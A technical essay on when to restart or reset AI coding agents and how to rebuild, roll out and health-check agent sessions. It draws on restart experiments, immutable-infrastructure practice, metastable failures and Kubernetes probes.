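The simplest warning sign is that a task is taking too long. An operator could restart any attempt that has not finished after a certain number of calls and repeat this until the budget runs out. Let S(t) be the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds within t calls. If the budget allows k full attempts of c calls each, with r calls left over, then

success rate = 1 − [1 − S(c)]ᵏ × [1 − S(r)].

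Suppose the budget is 30 calls and the cutoff is 10. A task that always takes 11 calls would succeed every time without the cutoff and never with it. On another task, half of the attempts succeed at the tenth call and the rest get stuck permanently. One long attempt succeeds 50 percent of the time, while three short ones give

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent.

Jain and Vedam prove that for any cutoff below the full budget, there is a possible task on which the cutoff does worse than an uninterrupted attempt. If the budget has room for at least two full attempts, there is also a task on which the cutoff does better.

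After ten calls without success, the two tasks in the example can look the same from outside, although the operator should continue with one and restart the other. The operator can't tell them apart with a clock alone and needs information about the particular task, such as how long earlier attempts at similar tasks took or whether some of its tests already pass.

The previous section's calculations depended on how the chance of failure changed with running time. Here the corresponding quantity is the chance that an unfinished attempt will finish at the next call. Restarting becomes more attractive if that chance falls as the attempt goes on, but if most successes come late, a restart throws away the calls that the agent needed to reach them.

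### Restarts on SymPy issues

Jain and Vedam tested these ideas in 194 runs on 19 software issues from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The issues belong to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that human developers have checked. After each of the agent's actions, the researchers ran hidden tests on a copy of its code, so they knew the exact call at which each attempt first succeeded.

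GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash each made five attempts at each of seven issues, with up to 30 calls per attempt. The researchers used these records to calculate what would have happened under different cutoffs. A cutoff of 16 was among the best for Luna. They then applied it to DeepSeek, and later to new issues with Luna.

| Model and issues | One attempt of up to 30 calls | Restart after 16 calls | Change |
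|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, first 7 | 82.86% | 85.14% | +2.29 points |
| DeepSeek, same 7 | 68.57% | 26.29% | −42.29 |
| Luna, 7 new issues | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Luna, 5 difficult issues | 4% | 0% | −4 |

DeepSeek solved many of the issues after call 16, so the cutoff stopped attempts that would have succeeded. Luna had no room to improve on the seven new issues because it had solved them all by call 15. On the difficult issues, its only success came at call 23.

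Luna's gain of 2.29 points came from a single failed attempt. On one issue, four attempts succeeded within nine calls and the fifth was still running at call 16. A fresh attempt at that issue had an estimated 80 percent chance of success. Since this was one attempt out of five on one issue out of seven, the effect on the average was

1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5 ≈ 2.29 percentage points.

The gain disappeared in a stricter test. The researchers chose a cutoff using six of the issues, applied it to the seventh, and repeated this for each issue in turn. Luna's success rate fell from 82.86 to 75.54 percent. The largest loss was on an issue that took between 8 and 16 calls to solve, because the cutoff chosen from the other six was 10.

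Restarting after a definite failure looked more promising. On four difficult issues with a 60-call limit, 17 of 20 attempts ended early because the model had given three invalid tool responses in a row. In a replay of the records, using the leftover calls for another attempt raised the estimated success rate from 5 to 9 percent. Interrupting attempts that were still running did not raise it further. The estimate depends on one successful attempt, but restarting after a definite failure is still sensible because an attempt that has already ended can no longer succeed.

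### Fresh context with the old files

The researchers also tested whether resetting the agent could rescue such attempts. They used the same four issues, with 20 ordinary attempts and 20 in which three invalid responses in a row triggered a reset. The reset discarded the conversation but left the code as it was. The new session received the original issue and a short list of changed files, then continued with the remaining calls.

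None of the 20 attempts with resets solved the issue, compared with one in 20 without them. The attempts with resets also cost 56.7 percent more on average, about 5.9 cents instead of 3.8, because every one used all 60 calls. But the share of attempts that ended in a format error fell from 90 percent to zero, so an operator who tracked only error messages would have concluded that the reset worked.

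However, Luna had succeeded only once in 40 earlier attempts at these four issues, so restartability was probably close to zero from the start. When restartability is zero, even a perfectly accurate alarm can't raise the success rate. The experiment gives no sign that old conversation was the main obstacle on these four issues, but clearing it might still help on easier ones. The reset also left any wrong edits in place.

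Finally, Jain and Vedam examined whether their records could justify a decision for any individual issue. Using the 130 attempts with a 30-call limit, they compared restarting with continuing at six points in each issue, separately for each model. Attempts were still running in 103 of these comparisons. For each of those, they calculated a range for both success rates and would judge one choice better only if the ranges did not overlap. They made the ranges wide enough to have at least a 95 percent probability of all being correct.

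None of the 103 comparisons met this standard. With only five attempts per issue, the ranges were very wide, so the result doesn't imply that restarting and continuing were equally good. This method needs 42 failures in a row even to establish that a success rate is below 10 percent for a single decision, or 90 when it covers all the comparisons. Operators rarely have that many attempts at one task. They usually have to combine results from similar tasks, which creates a different problem if some tasks are much harder than others.

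### Offering the old edits to a new attempt

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) obtained a clear improvement with a different design in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*. Its first part, FailFast, is a small language model that monitors a coding agent. It reads the issue, the agent's last eight steps and the latest step that changed the code, then predicts whether the attempt will fail. The researchers trained it on complete attempts and on how many of the initially failing tests passed after each edit. To avoid reacting to a few odd steps, FailFast waits until the agent has taken about 20 steps and raises an alarm only after repeatedly predicting failure.

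The second part, RestartSmart, starts a new session with a fresh budget, no earlier conversation and a clean copy of the code. It also gives the agent a tool for viewing, applying or removing the old session's edits. The edits are not applied at first, and the prompt describes them as unverified work from a stopped attempt. Wang and colleagues chose this over a written summary because they found that detailed summaries led the agent back to the old session's faulty reasoning.

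The test used 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, with five runs of each. Without intervention, Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6 percent. The table shows the results when the monitor was allowed to stop about a quarter of the attempts that would have succeeded. In a cold restart, the agent begins again without access to the old edits.

| Result | Cold restart | Old edits available |
|---|---|---|
| Failing attempts rescued after an alarm | 20.2% | 28.9% |
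| Successful attempts lost after a false alarm | 27.5% | 8.8% |
| Overall success rate | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

We can check these figures with the same reasoning as the alarm formula. The monitor stopped 38.8 percent of all attempts. About 22.8 percent of attempts were failures that it stopped correctly, and about 16.0 percent would have succeeded. The changes in the success rate are therefore

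cold restart: 22.8 × 0.202 − 16.0 × 0.275 ≈ +0.2 points

old edits available: 22.8 × 0.289 − 16.0 × 0.088 ≈ +5.2 points.

About three points of the five-point difference between the two methods came from preserving attempts that the monitor should not have stopped, and about two came from rescuing more failures. When a false alarm interrupted good work, the new session could often recover it. When RestartSmart captured the edits as soon as the alarm went off, it lost 18.8 percent of the attempts that would have succeeded. Waiting for the agent to finish a group of related edits reduced this to 8.8 percent.

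Failing attempts tend to run longer, so even a rule based only on the number of steps caught 50.9 percent of failures. FailFast caught 68.3 percent at the same target rate of false alarms. An operator who mainly wants to save money can use a stricter alarm and stop flagged attempts without restarting them. With a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent of successful attempts, FailFast saved 20.4 percent of all tokens, compared with 11.4 percent for the step count.

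The 5.2-point gain amounts to 26 more successes in 500 runs, which covered only 100 different issues. Gains were smaller with two other models, at up to 4.0 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 3.0 for Gemma4-31B. Wang and colleagues also set the alarm thresholds using predictions from the evaluation data, although they got nearly the same results in a check that kept threshold-setting and evaluation data separate.

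### Why the two designs gave different results

The two studies tested different operations on different tasks, so their results on restarting don't necessarily contradict each other. In Jain and Vedam's context reset, the new session started from the old files, so the agent had to notice and undo any bad edits. RestartSmart started the new session with clean files and let the agent decide whether to use the old edits. It also provided a fresh budget, while Jain and Vedam's agents had to finish within the original limit.

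The choice of tasks probably mattered too. Jain and Vedam tested the context reset on issues that Luna had almost never solved. Wang and colleagues used a wider range of issues. About four in ten of the attempts they stopped would have succeeded, so many of the saved edits must have been useful.

Old edits seem much less valuable when they all come from failed attempts. Jain and Vedam combined pairs of failed patches for their difficult issues, and none of the 19 combinations they tested worked. They also gave Luna all the failed patches for each issue, labeled as failures, and 12 calls to produce a solution. It solved none of the four issues.

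An operator can apply the useful part of RestartSmart without training a monitor. When an alarm stops a coding agent, the harness can save the edits, restore the original code and let the new session choose whether to use the edits. This is less suitable for an agent that sends messages or changes live records, because those actions can't be removed and reapplied like code edits.

### The context-contamination model

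*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) makes a stronger case for clearing the conversation. When an agent retries in the same session, the failed attempt stays in its context window, and Yang assumes this makes every later attempt more likely to fail.

In the model, an attempt consists of T steps and succeeds only if all of them do. Each step fails with probability ε₀ in a clean context and with a higher probability ε₁ after a failed attempt. The success rates for whole attempts are therefore

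p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ for a clean attempt

p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ for a contaminated one.

The first attempt is clean and every later one is contaminated. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹.

If the operator clears the context before every attempt, the chance becomes 1 − (1 − p₀)ᴷ.

Yang fitted the model to figures from Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, which covers a commercial coding agent. The agent solved 76.1 percent of issues at the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three. To match the second figure, p₁ has to be 0.113. With clean restarts, the predicted success rate within three attempts would be

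1 − (1 − 0.761)³ ≈ 98.6 percent.

Yang claims that clearing the context would let an agent solve 21 percent more tasks within the same number of attempts. The figure comes from dividing 98.6 by 81.2, which gives 1.21.

The paper has sign errors, but they don't affect this calculation. It defines a = log[1/(1 − p₀)] and b = log[1/(1 − p₁)]. Because p₁ is smaller than p₀, b is smaller than a (about 0.12 versus 1.43 with the fitted values), but the paper states that b is larger. The proof that clean restarts are better also assumes that p₁ is larger than p₀, contrary to the model, but a second sign error cancels this one. The conclusion still holds with the correct order, so clearing the context helps if p₁ is smaller than p₀.

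A third error does affect the advice, because it makes one of Yang's formulas unsuitable for operators to use. The formula is meant to give the number of steps per attempt that makes the best use of a fixed budget. The proof gets the sign of a second derivative wrong, so the formula gives the number with the lowest success rate under the paper's own approximation, instead of the highest.

### Are repeated attempts independent?

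The bigger problem with the 21 percent figure is its assumption that clean attempts are independent, with the same 76.1 percent chance of success on every issue. The 76.1 percent is an average over easy and hard issues. An agent that has just failed is more likely to be working on a hard issue, so its next attempt has less than a 76.1 percent chance of success, even with an empty context.

Differences in difficulty can explain Verdent's results without any contamination. Suppose the agent always solves 69.3 percent of the issues, solves another 13.6 percent half the time, and never solves the remaining 17.1 percent. Its first-attempt success rate is then

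69.3 + 0.5 × 13.6 = 76.1 percent,

and its success rate within three independent attempts is

69.3 + 0.875 × 13.6 = 81.2 percent.

These match the reported figures exactly, even though every attempt in the example is clean and clearing the context would add nothing. Yang reports that the contamination model fits Verdent's result to within 0.001, but this is no evidence for contamination, because the model has one adjustable value and only had to match one number. Verdent describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but does not say whether the later attempts had the earlier ones in context.

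Data from separate runs confirm that attempts at the same task are not independent in this sense. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, with no context shared between runs. One agent, using the model Devstral-2, solved 63.5 percent of issues in an average run. If every issue had that chance of being solved in each attempt, the agent would solve 99.4 percent at least once in five attempts and 10.3 percent all five times. The actual figures were 76.2 and 49.1 percent.

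These runs had no contamination, but fitting Yang's model to them gives a success rate of about 10 percent after a failure, down from 63.5 percent, which would look like severe contamination. Yang cites two other agents whose fresh attempts fell 35 to 37 points short of the prediction for independent attempts, and attributes the shortfall to differences in task difficulty. Verdent's shortfall was only 17.4 points, so differences in task difficulty could easily account for all of it.

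In other work on agent reliability, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) lists independence as an explicit assumption behind calculations of success over repeated attempts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tests this assumption and reports systematic violations.

The alarm formula has the same problem when an operator applies average figures to a mixture of tasks. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a cold restart succeeded 72.5 percent of the time after a false alarm but only 20.2 percent of the time after a correct one. With the overall success rate of 66.6 percent as p, the formula would predict a gain of almost 10 points from cold restarts, but the actual gain was 0.2 points. Jain and Vedam avoid this error by applying the formula to one task at a time. An operator with mixed tasks should estimate p from restarts that followed an alarm, not from the agent's general success rate.

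Contamination may still matter. Froger and colleagues' agents did worse when their sessions retained more history, so a failed attempt could plausibly harm the next one. To measure the effect, an operator would have to let an attempt fail, copy the files at that point, and run the next attempt from that copy both with and without the old conversation.

### Comparing both choices from the same point

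Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, used this kind of comparison to study a smaller intervention. Their agent, based on the model Qwen3-14B, did household tasks in a simulated text world. At a chosen point, the researchers sometimes replaced its view of the room with an outdated one. They then continued from the same state both with and without a refresh, in which the harness fetched the current view of the room and gave it to the agent.

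In one set of 106 tasks with outdated information, an immediate refresh rescued 17 tasks that would have failed but spoiled 10 that would have succeeded. An average would show only the net gain of seven. When the information had been correct all along, the refresh rescued two tasks and spoiled six, so even an extra step that looks harmless can disrupt an agent that is doing well.

A refresh sometimes helped even when the agent could not see the new observation. In a later test, a full refresh rescued ten tasks. When the harness ran the refresh but hid what it returned, the agent still completed eight of the ten. Without this comparison, the researchers might have credited all ten rescues to better information.

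Xiao and colleagues then trained a policy to predict success with and without a refresh, and to refresh only when the predicted gain justified the risk. Over 300 new test runs, it raised the success rate from 70.33 percent without refreshes to 73.33 percent, rescuing 11 runs and spoiling two. An alarm that only detected faulty observations, and triggered refreshes about as often, reached 72.33 percent. That difference is too small to show that predicting the benefit of a refresh works better than detecting the fault.

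An operator can evaluate a reset alarm the same way. When the alarm goes off in a test environment, the operator copies the session and its files, lets one copy continue, and resets the other. Over many alarms, the share of continued copies that succeed is the false alarm rate, and the share of reset copies that succeed is the restartability after an alarm. If the second share is higher, resetting at the alarm increases the number of completed tasks, and the operator can judge whether the increase is worth the extra tokens.

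## Replacing the running copy with a freshly built one

After a schedule or an alarm triggers a reset, the operator has to replace the running copy. This is easy if a written definition describes that copy exactly. But if people have changed the copy in place, a new one built from the definition will lack those changes, and there may be no one who remembers them.

### How a server becomes impossible to rebuild

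Chad Fowler's 2013 post on immutable infrastructure describes how servers get into this condition. During an outage, an administrator edits a configuration file directly on the server. The administrator means to add the change later to Chef, a tool that sets up servers from written instructions, but goes to bed without doing it. Critical work comes to depend on scheduled jobs that only one person knows about. After enough of these changes, new software can be installed on the server only in a particular way, and the staff can't safely replace the server because they no longer know everything it does.

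This is configuration drift, which Martin Fowler's *Phoenix Server* (2012) defines as unrecorded ad hoc changes to a system's configuration. Tools such as Chef can reduce drift by reapplying the written configuration at intervals, but they correct only the settings it covers. If the configuration doesn't mention scheduled jobs, a forgotten job will remain after every run. *Demo* (2026), a paper on a drift-detection tool, cites industry data suggesting that two-thirds of organizations see measurable drift every week.

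Immutable infrastructure prevents drift because nobody changes a server after an automated process has built it from a definition. The definition still describes the server, so anyone can use it to build another.

### From definition to rollback

*Immutable Server* (2013) describes most of the procedure:

1. Define: an engineer changes the written definition, which a version-control system stores along with its history.
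2. Build: an automated process installs everything on a clean machine and saves the result as a numbered image.
3. Test: automated tests run against the image. If they fail, no server starts from it.
4. Launch: new servers start from the image. Settings that differ between servers, such as a database address, come from outside.
5. Move traffic: requests go to the new servers, and the old ones finish what they have already accepted.
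6. Destroy: the operator deletes the old servers after saving any data and logs that must outlive them.
7. Roll back: if the new version causes trouble, the operator launches servers from the previous image.

Building the image once matters because the same instructions can give different results on different days. In InfoQ's *Virtual Panel on Immutable Infrastructure*, Mitchell Hashimoto, the founder of HashiCorp, points out that a configuration run that succeeds today may fail months later. An image contains the libraries it was tested with, so later changes to those libraries can't affect it.

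Hashimoto says rolling back saved his company from serious problems a few times and works best when the previous version is recent. A rollback replaces the software but not the data. If the new version has converted a database to a new format, the old version may not be able to read it.

An image can also become hard to rebuild if nobody has rebuilt it for a long time. At Wunderlist, a to-do list service, Chad Fowler's team made a new image for every change, released it in waves and rolled back if the measurements got worse. After Microsoft bought the company, the team left the system alone for long periods. Fowler told the CaSE Podcast that missed database maintenance eventually caused an outage, and that the team struggled to change the system because some outside software the build depended on no longer worked. An operator who keeps old images should still run the whole build regularly,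 even when there is nothing to change.

### Objections from practitioners

Mark Burgess, who created the configuration tool CFEngine, objected on InfoQ's panel that replacing a whole server to make a small change is like buying a new car because of a flat tire. Chad Fowler conceded that replacing a server was slower than fixing a live one. His compromise was to allow an emergency fix but mark the server for replacement. His team had done this by hand and planned to automate it. Hashimoto divides a server into layers, so that the application can be replaced without rebuilding the operating system beneath it.

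Fowler's compromise suits agents well. An operator can correct a false statement mid-session so the agent can finish its task, then add the correction to the written definition and reset the session when the task is done.

Databases are harder to replace because destroying the server may destroy the data. Fowler called them "cheats" and paid a cloud provider to run them. The long-lived state still accumulates, but on the provider's systems.

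Burgess also argued that an image fixes only a server's starting point, and that the server's condition depends on everything that happens after it starts. This objection applies even more strongly to agents, because two sessions started from the same image can hold completely different conversations an hour later. An operator can use the image version to find out what the agent started with, but needs the session log to find out what it has read since.

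### Easy replacement and root causes

Spinellis's objection that restarts hide bugs also applies to replacing servers. Hashimoto doubts this is a serious problem. The replacement comes from the same image and will probably fail in the same way, which makes the fault easier to reproduce.

His argument holds for faults that appear soon after a server starts, but less well for those that develop slowly. Fowler acknowledged that if servers live for less than a day, engineers will almost never see some problems. If one does occur, they may not think to check the server's age. He added, "Maybe that's OK." That is acceptable only while engineers keep replacing the servers. Regular reboots would have hidden the Patriot battery's clock error until a crew skipped them for a few days and discovered it in combat.

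Burgess also pointed out that throwing a server away destroys evidence. *Immutable Server* recommends sending log files to a central server, so that they survive if the original server crashes or is deliberately deleted. But logs record events and may not include the contents of memory or half-written files. To preserve those, the operator needs a snapshot, like the one in Gray's outage timeline.

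For an agent, a useful record would include:

- the version of the image and any settings that somebody changed for that session
- the session log, and the exact text in the context window at the end
- the memory files and workspace
- the session's age in hours, tasks and tokens
- the reason for the reset
- any outside actions that the agent had started

Saving all this after every routine reset may be too expensive, so an operator could save it after every failure and after a small random sample of healthy sessions. The sample shows what healthy sessions look like at the same age as the failed ones. Snapshots may contain customers' data, so they need restricted access and a deletion date.

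The operator should then count resets by cause. If a third of them follow the same misreading of an instruction, rewriting the instruction will do more good than resetting the agent faster.

### The evidence

Most of the evidence for immutable infrastructure is testimony from people who use or sell it. Hashimoto's company makes a tool for building images, and Burgess's makes one for changing systems in place. Thoughtworks' *Moving to phoenix server pattern* reports that one team needed several months of hard work to make the change. *An introduction to immutable infrastructure*, which O'Reilly produced with a company called Luminal, promises fewer failures but gives no measurements. In *Immutable Infrastructure, Immutable Code*, Chad Fowler argues that hidden problems build up faster with in-place changes than with replacement, but he gives no figures either.

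*The Making of Cloud Applications* (2014), an empirical study, draws its evidence on this subject from interviews. Four interviewees who rented servers in the cloud described the practice as immutable infrastructure. One of them no longer put login keys on servers, so nobody could change a server while it was running.

The tool in *Demo* reduced drift alerts by 73 percent while keeping 94 percent security coverage. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) tests whether AI agents can update a written definition to match a system that has drifted. Neither result shows that teams that replace their servers have fewer outages than teams that patch them, and none of the work cited here measures how many failures replacement prevents. The case for replacement rests on the sound argument that a system is easier to reproduce and repair when its contents are known.

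### What an agent's image contains

An agent's image has to specify everything that shapes a new session before its first task. Anthropic's hosted service already stores much of this. Anthropic's *Define your agent* describes an agent in that service as a reusable configuration that includes the model, the system prompt (instructions the model receives in every session), the tools and skills, and connections to outside services. Each change creates a new numbered version, and the service keeps the full history.

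Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a similar system. AWS's *AgentCore harness versioning and endpoints* says every update to a harness creates a complete version that nobody can alter. AWS also advises operators to keep a history of tool permissions, decision boundaries and the thresholds at which an agent must involve a person.

A complete image needs some parts that these configurations may not cover, including the agent's starting memory.

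| Part | What to record | How it can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and reasoning effort | On Anthropic's service, switching models resets the effort level unless the operator specifies one. |
| System prompt | Full text | Somebody overrides it for a single session. |
| Tools | Descriptions, settings and software versions | An outside service changes what a tool does. |
| Permissions | Which actions need approval | Anthropic's standard toolset allows every action unless the operator sets another policy. |
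| Starting memory | Reviewed notes, with a version number | The agent edits its notes as it works. |
| Harness and sandbox | Software versions and initial files | A rebuild installs a newer package. |

Starting memory is the part most likely to drift, because agents change it themselves. The operator can treat a session's new notes as proposals and add them to the next image only if they pass a check by a person or an independent test. If every session instead starts from the previous session's unchecked notes, the agent will resemble the hand-edited servers that Fowler warned about.

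Overrides for single sessions cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic's service lets an operator change the model, prompt or tools for one session without creating a new version. This is convenient for experiments, but the version number no longer fully describes that session.

On Anthropic's service, a lead agent can delegate work to helper agents. It keeps using the version of each helper that was current when somebody last set its list of helpers. After an operator updates a helper, the old and new versions can run side by side until the operator updates that list too.

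An operator who rents a model can name it in the image but can't store its weights there, so the previous image works only as long as the provider offers that model.

### When a reset is really an upgrade

A plain reset starts the same image again. If the agent then behaves differently, the cause is either the cleared state or ordinary variation between runs. If the operator also changes the model, prompt, tools, permissions or starting memory, that change may be the cause, and it may introduce new faults. The operator should therefore treat it as an upgrade, test it accordingly and be able to roll it back.

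Small changes can do noticeable harm. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three that made its coding agent worse in March and April 2026, although the models' weights stayed the same:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. Users found the agent less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
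- On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of testing had found no decline, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

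The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The March 26 bug would have been especially easy to mistake for aging, because it affected only sessions that had been idle. Starting a new session would have removed the symptoms until that session had also been idle for an hour. Resets would not have helped with the other two changes, which also affected new sessions.

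An operator can separate these causes by running the same tasks three ways: in the old session, in a new session from the same image, and in a new session from the previous image. If only the old session does badly, a reset should help. If both sessions on the current image do badly, the operator should roll back.

Resetting the agent and releasing a new image are also safer as separate steps. The operator can first reset the agent on its existing image, confirm that it works, and then release the new image to a small share of traffic, as a canary. AWS recommends marking the last configuration known to work well as the rollback target, since the most recent one may be the source of the trouble. It also advises automating the rollback so that it takes no more than five minutes.

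Rolling back an agent may require restoring its memory too. The new model may have dropped stored facts, as happened in AgingBench, and putting the old model back will not recover them.

### Moving work to the new copies

An operator can replace a group of agents gradually or all at once. In a rolling replacement, the operator replaces a few at a time. If the operator replaces two of 20 agents at a time, the other 18 keep working, but old and new versions handle tasks side by side until the operator has replaced them all. In a blue-green replacement, the operator starts a complete second set, tests it, and then sends all new work there. The old set stays ready in case the operator has to switch back. While both sets are running, the operator needs capacity for 40 agents instead of 20.

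The switch can be simple. AWS's *AgentCore Runtime versioning and endpoints* describes endpoints that each refer to a particular version. The operator can change which version an endpoint refers to while callers keep using the same endpoint.

In both methods, the old copies should drain, meaning they finish their current tasks but accept no new ones. IIS recycles its worker processes this way. Similarly, when an operator archives an agent in Anthropic's service, new sessions can't use it, but existing sessions continue to run. A web request usually ends in seconds, but an agent's task may last hours or days, so the operator needs a list of sessions still using the old version and a deadline for each to finish or write a handoff.

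During the switch, old and new agents may have access to the same accounts and files. Each task should have one recorded owner, and a new agent should take it over only after the old agent releases it or the operator stops that agent. Otherwise both may answer the same customer or edit the same code.

Draining can't prevent every interruption. An agent may still crash after asking a payment service to pay an invoice but before recording the result, and its replacement might pay the invoice again.

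The harness can avoid this by giving each payment a unique reference and writing it to the log before sending the request. If the new agent resends the request with the same reference, a payment service that checks for repeated references will return the first result instead of paying twice. If the service doesn't check, the agent should look for the payment in the account before retrying, and ask a person if it still can't tell whether the payment went through.

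### Copies that keep crashing

Automatic replacement can repeat a failure instead of fixing it. If the image contains a bad setting, each new copy will crash at startup and the harness will launch another, which is called a crash loop. If each copy crashes after five seconds and the harness replaces it immediately, there will be about 720 restarts in an hour.

The usual remedy is exponential back-off, which makes the wait longer after each failure. If the harness waits 10 seconds, then 20, 40, 80 and 160, and then five minutes each time, the same copy will restart 15 times in the first hour. After a few failures, the harness should stop restarting it, keep the evidence and either launch the previous image or alert a person. It can return to the 10-second wait once a copy has run normally for a while.

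An agent can get into a similar loop without crashing. A new session reads a false note, reaches the same wrong conclusion as the previous session, and triggers the same alarm. The process never exits, so a monitor that counts only crashes won't detect the loop. The harness should limit how many times it resets the agent on one task.

If many copies fail at the same moment and wait equally long, they will all retry together. *FailureAtlas* (2026) simulates 100 agents calling a model provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. Even with perfect coordination, serving each agent once would take almost seven minutes. If all 100 retried every second, they would send 6,000 requests a minute. *FailureAtlas* recommends exponential back-off with jitter, a random variation in each wait that spreads the retries out.

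### Restarting many agents at once

Planned resets can coincide too. Suppose an operator runs 100 agents, and each one is down for five minutes an hour while it resets, reads its handoff and inspects its project. The average number absent is

100 × 5/60 ≈ 8.3.

If the operator starts one reset every 36 seconds, eight or nine agents are absent at any time. If each agent resets at a random time, the number varies but seldom exceeds 15. If they all reset on the hour, all 100 are absent for the first five minutes of each hour. The average is the same in all three cases, but in the last one customers get no service during those five minutes, and the agents return to a backlog of work.

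A server that has just restarted may run below full capacity until its data matches the other servers' data, and the backlog of requests from the restart can make it fail again. Tech Briefs described this problem in a 2009 article on work for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

Sometimes the overload persists after its original cause has gone, because a feedback loop sustains it. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern metastable failure and called the original cause the trigger.

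*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90 percent of requests lets the system serve 3,000 a second, because only 300 reach the database. If the cache restarts empty, all 3,000 go to the database. Many of them time out before they can refill the cache, and users who try again add to the load. The system can then stay overloaded even though the cache is working again.

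They searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 failures of this kind, including four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Retries kept more than half of them going. About 45 percent of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty deployments and undetected bugs. In one case, a rolling restart triggered a partial outage of a Cassandra database. Some reports contained few details, so these classifications involve judgment.

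Restarting a service can cause a failure that persists after its trigger is gone, but it can also end one. During a load test at Twitter, long queues filled a service's memory, and freeing memory slowed the service, which made the queues longer. The success rate kept falling after load had returned to its earlier level, and it stayed below target until operators restarted the service. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues found that operators recovered more often by reducing load than by restarting, and that they reduced load directly in over 55 percent of cases.

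The servers that run language models have a similar weakness. A server can store its calculations for the earlier part of a conversation in a prefix cache, so it only has to process the new text at each turn. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (Huang and Liu, 2026) measured about 0.15 seconds for this step mid-session, compared with two seconds if the server had lost the stored calculations. When the server slows down, more sessions overlap and their stored calculations no longer fit in the cache. The server then discards each session's calculations before its next turn, and redoing them slows the server further.

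Huang and Liu ran 12 pairs of tests with identical sessions, but added extra sessions to one test in each pair for five minutes. In nine pairs, only the test with the extra sessions collapsed, and it had not recovered when the test ended 70 minutes later. In a separate experiment, they emptied the cache and interrupted running requests, as a server restart or model update would. This alone caused a lasting collapse in one of five runs. Another server program, SGLang, recovered in all three runs of a similar test, although it does not empty its cache while requests are running.

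Blocking new sessions restored normal service in only one of seven comparable collapsed runs, because the sessions already admitted kept competing for the cache. Pausing some of those sessions between turns restored service in all seven runs, in under five minutes. The same control, when applied from the start, prevented collapse in all three runs in which the researchers emptied the cache. To avoid a collapse after a restart, Huang and Liu recommend admitting sessions gradually while the cache refills.

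Retries can keep a model server overloaded even without this cache effect. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, sent calls at 60 percent of a server's capacity, apart from a surge of less than two minutes. The clients gave up on a call after 120 seconds and retried up to three times, so a call could produce four attempts:

4 × 0.6 = 2.4 times capacity.

Service recovered within nine minutes of the surge when calls were not retried, but with retries, none of the calls that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge succeeded. Canceling abandoned work on the server raised the success rate for those calls to between 12 and 38 percent but never restored normal service. Limiting retries to 10 percent of first attempts did restore it, although many calls from the surge went unanswered. The best way to complete every call was to connect each retry to the work already in progress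 instead of starting again. Every call then got an answer, though some answers were late.

The remedy for the 100 agents is to spread out their resets. If each new session must read 20,000 tokens, one server like Huang and Liu's needs up to two seconds to process them. Resetting all the agents together therefore creates up to 200 seconds of work at once, which staggering reduces to at most two seconds of work every 36 seconds. After an outage that has stopped all the agents, the operator can restart ten, wait for response times and error rates to settle, and then add more.

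## Testing the fresh copy and the reset policy

A reset can produce a session that is unfit to work, for example because its notes describe files that no longer exist, so the operator checks each new session before giving it work. A reset that produces a sound session can still be a waste if the old session would have done just as well. To find out whether resets help, the operator has to compare agents that reset with agents that don't.

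### Health probes

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers, automatically checks new copies of conventional programs. Its *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes three kinds of test that Kubernetes can repeat at intervals. The last column of the table suggests an equivalent of each for an agent.

| Probe | When it runs | What Kubernetes does if it fails | Equivalent for an agent |
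|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | Until it first succeeds | Kills the container and normally starts it again | The harness can reach the model, the tools and the files |
| Readiness | Throughout the container's life | Stops sending it requests but leaves it running | The handoff matches the files, and known tasks succeed |
| Liveness | After startup, throughout the container's life | Restarts it | The work is advancing, for example through newly passing tests |

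The startup probe protects programs that load slowly, because Kubernetes doesn't run the liveness and readiness probes until the startup probe succeeds. In an example from Kubernetes' *Configure Liveness, Readiness and Startup Probes*, the startup probe runs every 10 seconds and may fail 30 times, which gives the program five minutes to start.

Readiness and liveness probes are separate because a restart doesn't fix every problem. If an online shop's server loses contact with its database, restarting the server won't bring the database back. A readiness probe that checks the database keeps customer requests away from the server until the database returns, and a liveness probe that checks only the server leaves it running in the meantime.

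These probes check very little. An HTTP probe passes if the server returns a status code from 200 to 399, whatever the page contains, so an online shop that showed customers each other's orders would pass. If the server redirects the probe to a different host, Kubernetes counts that as a success and records a warning. A TCP probe passes if the port opens, even if the program closes the connection at once.

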